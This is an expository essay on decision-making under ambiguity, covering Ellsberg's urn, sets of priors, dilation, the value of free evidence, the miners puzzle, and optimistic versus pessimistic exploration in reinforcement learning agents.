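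Limits on the priors can also break the ties that far-fetched worlds cause. Under plain maximin, the possibility of a ruinous flood made all three options worth 0 to the pessimist. Suppose she is sure that the probability of a flood is at most 5 per cent, and otherwise allows any distribution over the three years. Rice is still worth 0 at worst, but wheat is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and the lease 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. She leases again, because the flood now reduces the worst-case value of every option by the same proportion.

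### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for sets of priors is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent chooses between two bets on its colour, then between two others. A winning bet pays $100, which counts as a utility of 1:

| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
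|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people seem to prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No averager can have both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, but the second requires the opposite, since yellow adds the same amount to both bets. The two pairs differ only in whether yellow wins, so these preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

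Ranking the bets by their lowest expected utilities in the table gives the common choices, and ranking them by their highest gives the opposite choices. If the agent puts weight *x* on the highest and 1 − *x* on the lowest, "black" is worth 2x/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + 2x/3. The agent then makes the common choices if *x* is below 1/2, is indifferent in both pairs if *x* is 1/2, and makes the opposite choices if *x* is above 1/2.

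Maximin over the colours alone can't explain this. Each of the four bets wins on at least one colour and loses on at least one, so they all have the same best case and the same worst case. The explanation depends on the agent knowing that a third of the balls are red.

A much milder pessimist also makes the common choices. Suppose her best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, and she gives the expected utility under that estimate a weight of ρ and the lowest expected utility a weight of 1 − ρ. "Black" is then worth ρ/3 and "red or yellow" (1 + ρ)/3. She prefers "red" and "black or yellow" whenever ρ is below 1, so she makes the common choices if she distrusts her estimate at all.

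Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that the agent grade priors by reliability, discard those below some threshold and apply maxmin expected utility to the rest. In their tennis example, a bettor knows the players in one match well and knows that they are evenly matched, but knows nothing about the players in another. Although she may give each player an even chance in both matches, she has no reason in the second to discard priors under which her player almost certainly loses, so she bets only on the first.

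Choquet expected utility gives similar results without starting from priors. The agent gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of two mutually exclusive events needn't add up to the weight of "one or the other". A bet with prize 1 is worth the weight of the event that wins it. In the encyclopedia's example, black and yellow each get 1/9, but "black or yellow" gets 2/3. "Red or yellow" gets 4/9, so the agent again makes the common choices. Schmeidler had shown that when the weights satisfy a condition called convexity, the rule is equivalent to maxmin expected utility over the priors that give every event at least its weight. In the example, these are the priors with at least 10 black and at least 10 yellow balls.

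### The axioms behind the rule

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for the pessimist's version. In their framework, an option assigns each world a lottery with known odds. Four of the axioms are familiar: the agent ranks all options transitively, its preferences are continuous, it never objects to a better result in some world, and it isn't indifferent between everything. The other two distinguish it from an averager:

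- **Certainty-independence.** If the agent prefers *a* to *b*, it still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportions, with the same guaranteed lottery.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If *a* and *b* are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximises its lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Only one such set is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its limits and all mixtures of its members. Reversing the axiom of uncertainty aversion gives the optimist's rule.

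An averager also satisfies independence for mixtures with options that are not guaranteed. The earlier bet on a coin of unknown bias shows why a pessimist can't. She ranks calling heads and calling tails equally, but when each is mixed with calling tails, she prefers the first mixture because it hedges, while the second is still a call of tails. Mixing with a guaranteed lottery provides no hedge, so the pessimist still satisfies certainty-independence.

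An optimist can reject both uncertainty aversion and Milnor's convexity condition for the same reason, since both require that hedging never hurt. The theorem also derives the set of priors from the agent's preferences, so the set need not match the evidence. Two people with the same information about Ellsberg's urn can have different sets because one is more cautious.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates evidence from caution by applying two rules to the same set of priors. An agent's preference for one option over another is "objectively rational" if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every prior. It is "subjectively rational" if the first has at least as high a minimum expected utility across the priors. The farmer who knows the probability of a normal year objectively prefers wheat to the lease, since wheat is worth at least 5. Rice is better than wheat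 if q is above 0.375 and worse if q is below it, so she can rank those two only by the pessimistic rule, which compares their minimums.

She could also use a rule called maximality, which permits any option unless some alternative is better under every prior. Here it rules out the lease and permits both crops. In Ellsberg's urn it permits all four bets, so it allows the common choices but doesn't explain them.

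### Programs with known and unknown odds

An agent often knows the odds of some things and has no probabilities for others. Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, represent both kinds of uncertainty in logic programs. An answer set program is a list of logical rules, and its answer sets are complete situations that fit the rules. In the probabilistic version, the programmer attaches probabilities to some facts. Even once the truth of those facts is fixed, the rules may allow several answer sets, and the programmer doesn't have to say how probable each one is.

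In their advertising example, Anna goes shopping with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.5. A company can target either of them with an advertisement, at a cost of 2 each. If Anna is targeted and goes shopping, she buys spaghetti, worth 6 to the company, or steak, worth 1. Under the same conditions, Bob buys spaghetti or beans, each worth 7. The company has only one packet of spaghetti.

To find the lower utility of a plan, the company takes the least profitable answer set for each combination of shoppers, then averages over the combinations. For the upper utility, it takes the most profitable answer set instead. If it targets both people, the calculation is:

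| Who shops | Probability | Lowest revenue | Highest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 8 | 13 |
| Anna only | 0.4 | 1 | 6 |
| Bob only | 0.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

After subtracting 4 for the advertisements, targeting both Anna and Bob is worth between 0.3 and 4.3. Targeting only Anna is worth between −1.2 and 2.8, and targeting only Bob is worth exactly 1.5. The pessimist therefore targets Bob and the optimist targets both. An averager also needs the probability that Anna chooses spaghetti when she shops, and targets both if it is above 0.3.

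This is maxmin expected utility with a set of priors that contains every way of dividing each combination's probability among its answer sets. A company that ignored the known odds and applied plain maximin would target nobody, because Anna and Bob might both stay at home. The order of the steps also affects the computation. Azzolini and colleagues use a three-layer algorithm that finds the extreme answer sets for each combination, averages over the combinations and then compares the plans. Their simpler method, which lists every case, must generate at least 2^(d+n) answer sets for d yes-or-no decisions and n uncertain facts.

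### How looking at a coin can make a bet worse

When an agent with a set of priors learns something, the usual method is to update each prior separately and drop any that gave the observation a probability of zero, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. This seems a natural extension of what an averager does, but it can leave the agent with less precise probabilities than before.

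Suppose a friend guesses the result of a match between two unfamiliar teams, the Reds and the Blues, by tossing a fair coin. He picks the Reds if it lands heads and the Blues if it lands tails. A draw is impossible, and the coin has no connection with the match. The pessimist admits every probability *y* from 0 to 1 that the Reds will win. The probability that the guess is right is

0.5 × y + 0.5 × (1 − y) = 0.5,

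whatever *y* is. If she then sees heads, the guess is right exactly when the Reds win, so its probability becomes *y*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If she sees tails, it becomes 1 − y, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. This is dilation: every possible result of the observation widens the range of probabilities for some event.

A ticket that costs 4 pays 10 if the guess is right. Before the pessimist sees the coin, the ticket has an expected gain of 5 − 4 = 1 under every prior. Afterwards its expected gain could be anything from −4 to 6, whichever way the coin landed, so she won't buy it. If she foresees this, she assigns a value of 0 to looking at the coin and a value of 1 to buying the ticket without looking, so she would pay up to 1 not to look.

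With only a set of worlds, an added assumption could never lower the pessimist's value. Here, seeing either result of the coin toss lowers it from 1 to 0. A strong Red team helps the guess after heads exactly as much as it hurts it after tails, so these effects cancel when she averages over the fair coin. Once she has seen the coin, she can no longer average over its two sides. A pessimist who had no probabilities even for the coin would value the ticket at −4 from the start, and looking would not lower that value.

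The range of probabilities for a single event doesn't show whether that range will dilate. Before the toss, "the guess is right" and "a second fair coin will land heads" both have probability 0.5 under every prior, but seeing the first coin dilates only the range for "the guess is right". According to the encyclopedia, lower and upper probabilities leave out part of the agent's state of belief. Here they leave out the link between the guess and the match.

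Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first general study of dilation. Their *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993) examines the conditions under which it occurs and identifies sets of priors around the uniform distribution that are immune to it. Their *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain statistical models dilation also appears asymptotically, so more data need not remove it.

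### What is the observation worth to an optimist?

The optimist buys the ticket after either result, because it could then have an expected gain of 6. How much she would pay to look depends on how she scores the future. The table gives the value of each course of action before the toss:

| | Buy without looking | Look, scored by later valuation | Look, later choice scored by today's priors | Look, with commitment to the best plan |
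|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the optimist judges whether to look by how she will value her prospects afterwards. She expects to value them at 6 whichever side comes up, so she would pay up to 5 to look. But she will buy the ticket either way, and always buying has an expected gain of exactly 1 under every prior she admits today. None of those priors supports the increase to 6.

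A plan can be worth more than 1 to her only if it treats heads and tails differently. Buying only after heads has an expected gain of 0.5 × (10y − 4) = 5y − 2, which could be as high as 3. If she could bind herself to that plan, she would pay up to 2 to look. Otherwise she wouldn't carry it out, because she would also want to buy after tails.

An averager doesn't face this ambiguity. If she gives the Reds an 80 per cent chance, she buys after heads, for an expected gain of 4, and declines after tails. Looking is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 by all three methods. She will later still agree with the plan she would make now, whereas both extreme agents may depart from theirs, which economists call dynamic inconsistency.

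### Can a different way of updating help?

Ellsberg's urn produces the same problem without dilation's special set-up. Suppose someone will tell the pessimist whether the ball is yellow before she chooses between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Without this information she chooses "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3. If she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she chooses red, because the probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1 and that of black between 0 and 2/3. She would pay not to hear the information, because she foresees that it would leave her with the equivalent of "red or yellow", whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/3.

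Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. "Not yellow" was most probable if the urn held no yellow balls, so the pessimist keeps only that prior, gives black a probability of 2/3 and chooses black, as she had planned. In the other pair, in which yellow loses, she had planned to choose red, but maximum-likelihood updating makes her switch to black. She would have kept to her plan in that case if she had updated every prior.

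So each method works for one pair and fails for the other. No method that depends only on the observation could work for both, because she planned differently for the two pairs but faces the same choice between red and black after "not yellow". Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't help with the friend's guess either, because every prior gave heads a probability of 0.5, so she keeps them all.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 to restrict the set of priors instead. Their condition, rectangularity, requires the agent to admit every combination of the probabilities she admits for the results of an observation and those she admits for what follows each result. In the match example, the probability that the guess is right is *y* after heads and 1 − *y* after tails. A rectangular set lets these two probabilities vary independently. It therefore includes a prior under which the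 guess is certain to be wrong whichever way the coin lands, so the ticket is worth −4 to the pessimist from the start. She refuses it, and looking does not change her decision.

To make her earlier and later choices agree, she has to stop using her knowledge that a coin toss picks the winner half the time. In the urn, if she expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, a rectangular set lets the probability of red vary from 1/9 to 1, even though she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. She then prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", so the rule no longer produces the choices that motivated it. Rectangularity is a sensible requirement if her uncertainty concerns each stage separately, but her uncertainty about the friend's guess does not.

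### Sticking to a plan

The pessimist could also keep her original priors and carry out the plan that was best under them. Looking at the coin and then buying regardless of the result has an expected gain of 1 under every prior, the same as buying without looking. If she can commit to that plan, she has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the coin. More generally, free information can't hurt an agent that chooses a plan and keeps to it, because one available plan is to ignore the information.

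It is hard to explain why she should keep to the plan after heads, when the ticket might lose 4 on average and she is free to decline. Infra-Bayesianism offers an answer through its update rule. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this theory in AI alignment research, for agents whose environment is too complex for them to model exactly. After an observation, the agent keeps the reduced probabilities in each prior instead of rescaling them to add up to 1 again. It stores with them the expected utility it would have obtained from the results that did not occur.

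Suppose the pessimist had planned to buy after either result, and the coin lands heads. For each *y*, she adds two numbers:

1. The heads part, which she can still affect. Buying contributes 0.5 × (10y − 4) = 5y − 2, and declining contributes 0.
2. The stored tails part, which is 0.5 × (10(1 − y) − 4) = 3 − 5y.

If she buys, the sum is 1 for every *y*. If she declines, it is 3 − 5*y*, which could be as low as −2, so she buys. The priors under which the Reds are weak no longer deter her, because under those priors she would have done well after tails.

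This rule makes an agent's later choices agree with its earlier plan without enlarging the set of priors. But it is no longer a rule for beliefs alone, because the stored number depends on the agent's utilities and on what it would have done after tails. Someone who thinks a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen will object that the coin did not land tails, so the pessimist is considering a gain she now knows she won't receive.

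### Is it irrational to refuse free evidence?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an averager never expects to lose from free evidence, because she can still choose the option she would have chosen without it, and may be able to do better. "Free" here means that the evidence doesn't change what the outcomes are worth. Learning who the murderer is before reading a novel, for example, isn't free, because it makes the novel less enjoyable to read.

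Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that aversion to information counts against treating Ellsberg choices as rational. They thought people follow a rule of thumb that works well when someone else might rig the odds, and misapply it to an urn that nobody has rigged. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the apparent aversion reflects a trade-off between information and commitment. His reply fits the ticket example. If the pessimist could commit in advance, looking would be worth as much to her as not looking, so she is paying to prevent her later self from declining. That makes her behaviour understandable, although an averager wouldn't need such protection.

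Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise probabilities are not irrational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise probabilities allows such payments. They keep the usual updating method and ask whether another decision rule would do better. They also assume that the agent can't control her future choices and must predict them, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast.

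If we treat the set of priors as a committee with one prior per member, Good's theorem doesn't imply that the committee should unanimously decide to look. It implies only that each member would want to look if she could then decide alone. But after the coin lands, the whole committee decides, and a member who is sure that the Reds will win can't count on the others to buy after heads.

Bradley and Steele prefer maximality, the rule that let the farmer plant either crop. After either result of the toss, it permits both buying and declining, so the agent can't predict what she will do. A committee member who is sure of the Reds would count buying after heads as a gain of 6 and buying after tails as a loss of 4. Depending on the later choices, looking is worth 3, 1, 0 or −2 to her. Not looking is worth 1, or slightly less if the agent has to pay to avoid looking. Neither looking nor not looking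 is clearly better, so the rule permits both.

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. For each prior, one permitted sequence of later choices is the one an averager with that prior would make. By Good's theorem, looking and then making those choices is at least as good under that prior as not looking, so not looking can't be better for every way the later choices might go. They conclude that the original demand was too strong, and that a rule may permit paying to avoid free evidence as long as it never requires it.

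They also argue that no plausible rule can do better. An agent that ranks all its options but violates independence strongly enough will sometimes pay to avoid evidence, as the pessimist did with the yellow ball. An agent that follows maximality is not obliged to pay, because it leaves some options unranked.

But the permission is very broad. In the ticket example, looking could turn out as badly as −2 for the committee member who is sure of the Reds. By Bradley and Steele's definition, looking counts as better than paying only if the payment leaves the agent with less than −2. She may therefore pay up to 3 to avoid seeing the coin, even though the ticket is worth only 1 to her without looking and a pessimist would never pay more than 1.

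## Which agent seeks information, and which learns by acting?

An agent with a set of priors may pay to avoid free information, but an optimist or a pessimist with only a set of worlds never has a reason to. Suppose a forecaster offers to answer a question about the weather before the farmer decides what to do with her field. The farmer knows which answers are possible and that exactly one is true. How much should she pay to hear it?

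The farmer can value the plan of listening first and then choosing as she would any other option, because it too has an outcome in every world. In each world she hears the true answer, drops the worlds it excludes and picks an option by her usual rule. The information is worth the value of this plan minus the value of choosing now.

### What is a forecast worth?

The optimist doesn't object to a free forecast, but she wouldn't pay for even a perfect one. She already values her prospects at 10, the highest number in her table, which rice pays in a wet year. Her best case is still 10 if she listens to the forecast first. If the year is wet, the forecast won't rule that out, so she can still choose an option that might pay 10, and no plan can pay more.

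Hearing an answer can't make the pessimist worse off. Like any added assumption, it can't lower the worst case of the option she would have chosen without it, and she switches only to an option with a higher worst case.

But the pessimist gains only if every possible answer raises the amount she can guarantee. A perfect forecast would let the farmer earn 10 from rice in a wet year, 7 from wheat in a normal year and 4 from the lease in a dry year. The worst of these is 4, which the lease already guarantees, so the pessimist wouldn't pay for the forecast either. In the earlier coin bet, a correct call pays 10 and declining pays 4. If the pessimist knew how the coin would land, she would be sure of 10, so she would pay up to 6 to find out before betting. An averager with equal weights would pay only 5, since the bet is already worth 5 to her.

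I. J. Good's theorem, mentioned earlier, covers the averager. The proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out in full, compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. Suppose the farmer gives the three years equal weight and can ask whether the year will be dry. The next table splits each option's expected utility into the part that comes from each answer:

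| | Not dry | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 14/3 | 0 | 14/3 |
| Plant wheat | 12/3 | 3/3 | 15/3 |
| Lease the land | 8/3 | 4/3 | 12/3 |

Without the answer, she has to pick one row, and the best total is 15/3 = 5. With it, she can pick the highest number in each column, which gives 14/3 + 4/3 = 6, so the answer is worth 1 to her. Information never has a negative value, because each number in the best row is at most the highest in its column. It is worth nothing only if some option is at the top of every column. A perfect forecast would bring her to 7, so it would be worth 2 to her.

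Good was responding to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, then a horse's chance of winning given one fact and its chance given twenty facts are both correct, and Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that a bettor who uses all twenty facts can expect to do at least as well as one who uses only one. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued in 1931 that someone who places a series of bets can expect to gain at least as much if she has more evidence.

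Good's result holds only for free evidence. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false as a general claim and examines what the proof assumes.

The Hurwicz rule can make information harmful even when it is free and does not change the situation. In the earlier case where this rule violated the sure-thing principle, the farmer leases when she does not know whether the year will be normal, but she would plant rice if she knew, whatever the answer. Before hearing the answer, she values the lease at 6 and planting rice whatever the year at 5. She would therefore pay up to 1 not to hear it, unless she could bind herself to lease.

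### The miners puzzle

A well-known case separates the three agents more sharply. In the version in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010), ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other shaft drowns all ten, and blocking neither divides the water, so that only the miner lowest in the shaft drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane take the case from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980).

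| Lives saved | Miners in A | Miners in B | Best | Worst | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The pessimist and the averager with equal weights block neither shaft. If they could phone the mine and learn where the miners are, they would be sure of saving ten instead of nine, so the call is worth one life to both. The optimist blocks one of the shafts and doesn't care which. The call is worth nothing to her because her plan already has a best case of ten, and she wouldn't call if delaying the sandbags did any harm.

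An averager who has some idea where the miners are can also stop asking. She blocks shaft A without calling if she gives it a probability *q* above 0.9, since 10*q* is then more than 9. Calling would save 10(1 − *q*) more lives on average, which is half a life at 95 per cent.

Kolodny and MacFarlane use the case to study the word "ought". It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, yet they clearly ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", is not valid for conditionals of this kind. The sure-thing principle doesn't produce the same conflict, because it applies only when the agent would choose the same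 option under each answer.

The case also shows a limit of the optimist's rule. The rescuers know that blocking neither shaft is not the best choice in any possible world. An optimist always chooses an option that is best in at least one world, so she would not choose a compromise unless it saved all ten miners.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, builds a logic in which an agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. With the values 10, 0 and 9 and equal weights, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. In another example, a doctor, Alice, has to choose between two drugs. The first works almost every time, but does nothing for patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40 per cent of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether her patient has the allergy, so she weights both possibilities equally. The first drug then scores 50 and the second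 40, and she gives the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, and in Cignarale's logic Bethany ought to tell Alice.

Before Alice hears anything, learning whether the patient is allergic is worth (100 + 40)/2 − 50 = 20 to her. A pessimistic doctor gives the second drug, which guarantees 40. The test is worth nothing to her because she would still get 40 if she learned that the patient was allergic. The miners' telephone call was worth something to the pessimist because either answer let her improve on her safe option.

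All these calculations assume that the agent has considered the true answer. In a variant by Kolodny and MacFarlane, an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about the flow of water. He sees that a clay wall will collapse, so blocking A would drown one miner wherever the miners are, while blocking neither would save all ten or drown all ten. The rescuers had assumed that the water would divide evenly. None of the worlds they considered fits what the adviser knows, so they would have put no value on hearing it, and blocking neither, which they considered safe, could kill everyone.

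### A hundred rounds with an unknown machine

So far the agent has chosen only once, after someone else supplied the information. When choices repeat, an agent can also learn from its own results. Suppose it chooses between two machines in each of 100 rounds. The old machine pays 5 every time. The new machine pays either 0 every time or 10 every time, and the agent doesn't know which.

The optimist starts with the new machine because it could pay 10 a round. If it does, she stays with it and ends with 1000. If it pays 0, she learns that she is not in the better world, switches to the old machine for the other 99 rounds and ends with 495. The pessimist never plays the new machine and ends with 500. She also never finds out what it pays, because playing the old machine tells her nothing about the new one.

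If the averager gives the better world a probability of *p*, trying the new machine once and then using the better of the two is worth 1000p + 495(1 − p) to her. This is more than the other plan's 500 when 505*p* is more than 5, so she tries the new machine if *p* is above 1/101. With N rounds the threshold is 1/(N + 1), so if she had only one round, she would need *p* to be above 1/2. More rounds lower the threshold because, if the new machine turns out to be better, she can use it in all the rounds that remain.

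The optimist would pay nothing for information, yet she finds out most readily, though she doesn't act in order to learn. She tries the new machine because she values it at 10 a round, which is what it pays in its best world, and a disappointing result then removes that world from her set of possible worlds. She would have refused to pay to be told beforehand what the machine paid, because her prospects were already worth 1000 to her and no answer could raise that value.

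The difference shows when the machines in the example pay out only at the end, so that the agent sees no results until round 100. An averager who gives the better world a 10 per cent probability then keeps to the old machine, because the new one is worth only 1 a round on average and she can no longer learn anything by trying it. The optimist plays the new machine 100 times and ends with either 1000 or nothing.

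The pessimist won't pay for information in this example either. If she learned that the new machine paid 0, she would end with 500, which she can already guarantee. She might switch if an adviser told her for free that the machine pays 10, but she won't find this out herself, because a trial could cost her 5.

If the set contains no catastrophic world, the optimist does at most 5 worse than the best she could have done, whereas the pessimist may do 500 worse. Anyone who judges by minimax regret therefore tries the machine.

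### When one trial can be ruinous

We can add a third possible world in which the new machine pays nothing and a single trial of it wrecks the old one, leaving the agent with nothing for the remaining rounds.

| | New machine always pays 10 | New machine always pays 0 | One trial ruins everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the new machine | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Try it, then use the better machine | 1000 | 495 | 0 |
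| Learn which world it is, then choose | 1000 | 500 | 500 |

The optimist still tries the new machine, because the added world doesn't change its best case. She would also still pay nothing to learn which world is real, although this knowledge could now save her 500. The averager tries the machine only if

505p − 495r > 5,

where *r* is the probability of ruin. If she gives the best world 10 per cent, she tries it as long as ruin has a probability below about 9 per cent.

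Suppose she thinks ruin has a probability of 10 per cent as well. A trial is then worth 496 to her, less than the 500 she gets from the old machine, so she stays with the old machine. Learning which world is real would be worth 550 − 500 = 50 to her, so she would pay up to ten rounds' income for that information, even though she would not run a trial to get it.

No rule can avoid this problem. Any agent that does well in the world where the new machine pays 10 must try it at some point. Until then it has only seen the old machine pay 5, which is also what it would have seen in the ruinous world, so it would try the new machine there too. An agent could decide at random whether to try it, but that would only divide the risk between the two worlds.

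### Optimism as a way to explore

Computer scientists have studied these repeated choices in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and acts again. Each world here is an environment that determines how observations and rewards depend on all the agent's actions so far.

R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies the optimist's rule to environments with a limited number of states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. R-max assumes that an action in a given state leads to the maximum reward until it has tried that action there often enough, and then it uses the results it has seen. The agent therefore either earns about as much as possible or soon reaches something unfamiliar and learns from it.

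Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, dropped the restriction to such environments. Their agent starts with a finite list of environments and assumes that the real one is on it. In the simplest case, nothing in any environment happens by chance. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Among the environments that fit its experience so far, it finds the one in which it could earn the most, and a policy that would earn this amount there. (A policy is a complete rule for acting.)
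2. It follows the policy until something happens that the environment doesn't predict.
3. It crosses out every environment that its experience now contradicts, and starts again.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that from some point on, this agent acts as well as anyone could who knew the real environment. Each disappointment removes at least one environment from a finite list, so the disappointments must eventually stop. After that, everything happens as the agent's favourite environment predicts, and the agent earns what it expected. No policy could earn more in any environment still on the list, including the real one.

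The agent may never find out which environment is real. If its favourite environment is wrong but correctly predicts everything along the path the agent takes, the agent loses no reward through its mistake. The optimist in the 100-round example would likewise never try a third machine that couldn't pay more than 4.

The proof also gives a limit on how long the agent can do badly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward counts γ times as much for each step the agent has to wait for it, where γ is less than 1. The agent's value is within ε of the best possible in all but at most

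|M| × log(ε(1 − γ)) / (γ − 1)

steps, where |M| is the number of environments on the list. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 46 steps for each environment. It is a mild limit for three environments, but ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 environments and a limit of about 47,000 steps.

When environments involve chance, experience may never strictly rule one out, because a machine that usually pays 10 can still pay 0 many times in a row. The agent therefore crosses out an environment once its experience is less than *z* times as probable in that environment as in the one where it is most probable. Bad luck could make the agent cross out the real environment, but Sunehag and Hutter show that, with a probability of at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), where |M| is the number of environments, the agent eventually gets and stays as close to the best possible value as one likes. With 11 environments and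 *z* = 0.001, that probability is at least 99 per cent.

An averager has no such guarantee. Sunehag and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent can fail to become optimal even if it gives every environment on a finite list some probability. In the machine example without the ruinous world, if the rounds never end and γ is 0.9, an averager who gives the better world a probability below 1/11 never tries the new machine. If that machine would have paid 10, she earns half of what she could have, forever. By her own probabilities this isn't a mistake, since she expected a trial to lose more than it gained.

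The results change when the list of environments is infinite. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) considers every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it acts optimally in the limit in every environment, which requires it to stop exploring eventually. A weakly optimal agent may keep exploring forever, but less and less often. The paper proves that no strongly optimal agent exists for any reasonable way of discounting later rewards. Weakly optimal agents exist for some discounting methods, including the geometric discounting that Sunehag and Hutter use, but no computer program can carry out these agents' policies.

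Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoided the negative result by letting the agent explore at random times. The earlier proof applies to agents whose past experience determines what they do next. Unlike the optimist, the new agent explores in order to learn, and it is more likely to explore the more it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the environment. Its value approaches the best possible with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, provided that it doesn't look indefinitely far ahead.

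None of these guarantees protects an agent from the ruinous machine. Sunehag and Hutter compare the agent with the best anyone could do from the point it has already reached. Once the optimist has wrecked both machines, every policy earns nothing, so whatever she does is optimal and the theorem still holds. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that such traps rule out regret bounds in general environments. A regret bound limits how far an agent's total reward can fall short of what it could have earned from the start.

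### Why a fixed record favours pessimism

The optimist's method depends on being able to test her hopes, which an agent learning from a fixed record can't do. Suppose a farmer has inherited her neighbours' accounts and must choose one crop for good. The accounts cover a thousand harvests of barley, so she knows it pays between 4.9 and 5.1 on average. They cover only two harvests of saffron, which could pay anything from 1 to 10. An optimist plants saffron, and a pessimist plants barley.

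If she could change her mind every year, planting saffron would soon correct her estimate. But when she can't revise her choice, ranking crops by their upper limits favours those with the least data in the record. Research on learning from fixed data (offline reinforcement learning) has therefore often used lower limits instead.

Suppose every crop's true average lies between its limits. Then the two rules have different guarantees:

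- The optimist's crop has the highest upper limit, so no crop can be better than that. She falls short of the best crop by at most the gap between the limits of the crop *she chooses*.
- The pessimist's crop is worth at least its own lower limit, which is at least as high as the best crop's lower limit. She falls short of the best crop by at most the gap between the limits of the *best* crop.

If the agent can keep acting, the optimist's guarantee improves over time, because she learns more about a crop each time she plants it, which narrows the gap. With a fixed record, the gap stays wide (9 in this example). The pessimist's guarantee is useful if the record covers some very good crop thoroughly, even if it has little data on the others. Here, if saffron is worth 10, the pessimist loses about 5 a year by planting barley. Both guarantees require the future to be like the record.

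### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Cohen and Hutter cite Matthias Heger's 1994 algorithm for maximising the worst possible return. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Later methods accounted only for small errors in the agent's model of its environment. But an agent could be confident that its errors were small everywhere only if it had already observed every kind of failure it was supposed to avoid.

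Cohen and Hutter's agent is Sunehag and Hutter's optimist with a minimum in place of the maximum. It assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of environments and updates those probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects environments from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these environments.

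Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the world where the new machine always pays 10, 30 per cent to the world where it always pays 0, and 10 per cent to ruin. If β is 0.5, the agent considers only the first world and tries the new machine. If β is 0.8, it also considers the second world, and if β is 0.95, it considers all three. In both of these cases, it stays with the old machine.

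The agent can learn about options it would never try on its own by asking a mentor, perhaps a person, to choose an action for it. To decide when to ask, it randomly draws an environment and a guess about the mentor's policy, according to its current probabilities. It asks the mentor when the value of following that policy in that environment would exceed its own worst-case value by at least a random margin, or when its worst-case value is zero. If the mentor picks the new machine and it pays 10, the pessimist removes the other two worlds from its list and switches to the new machine as well.

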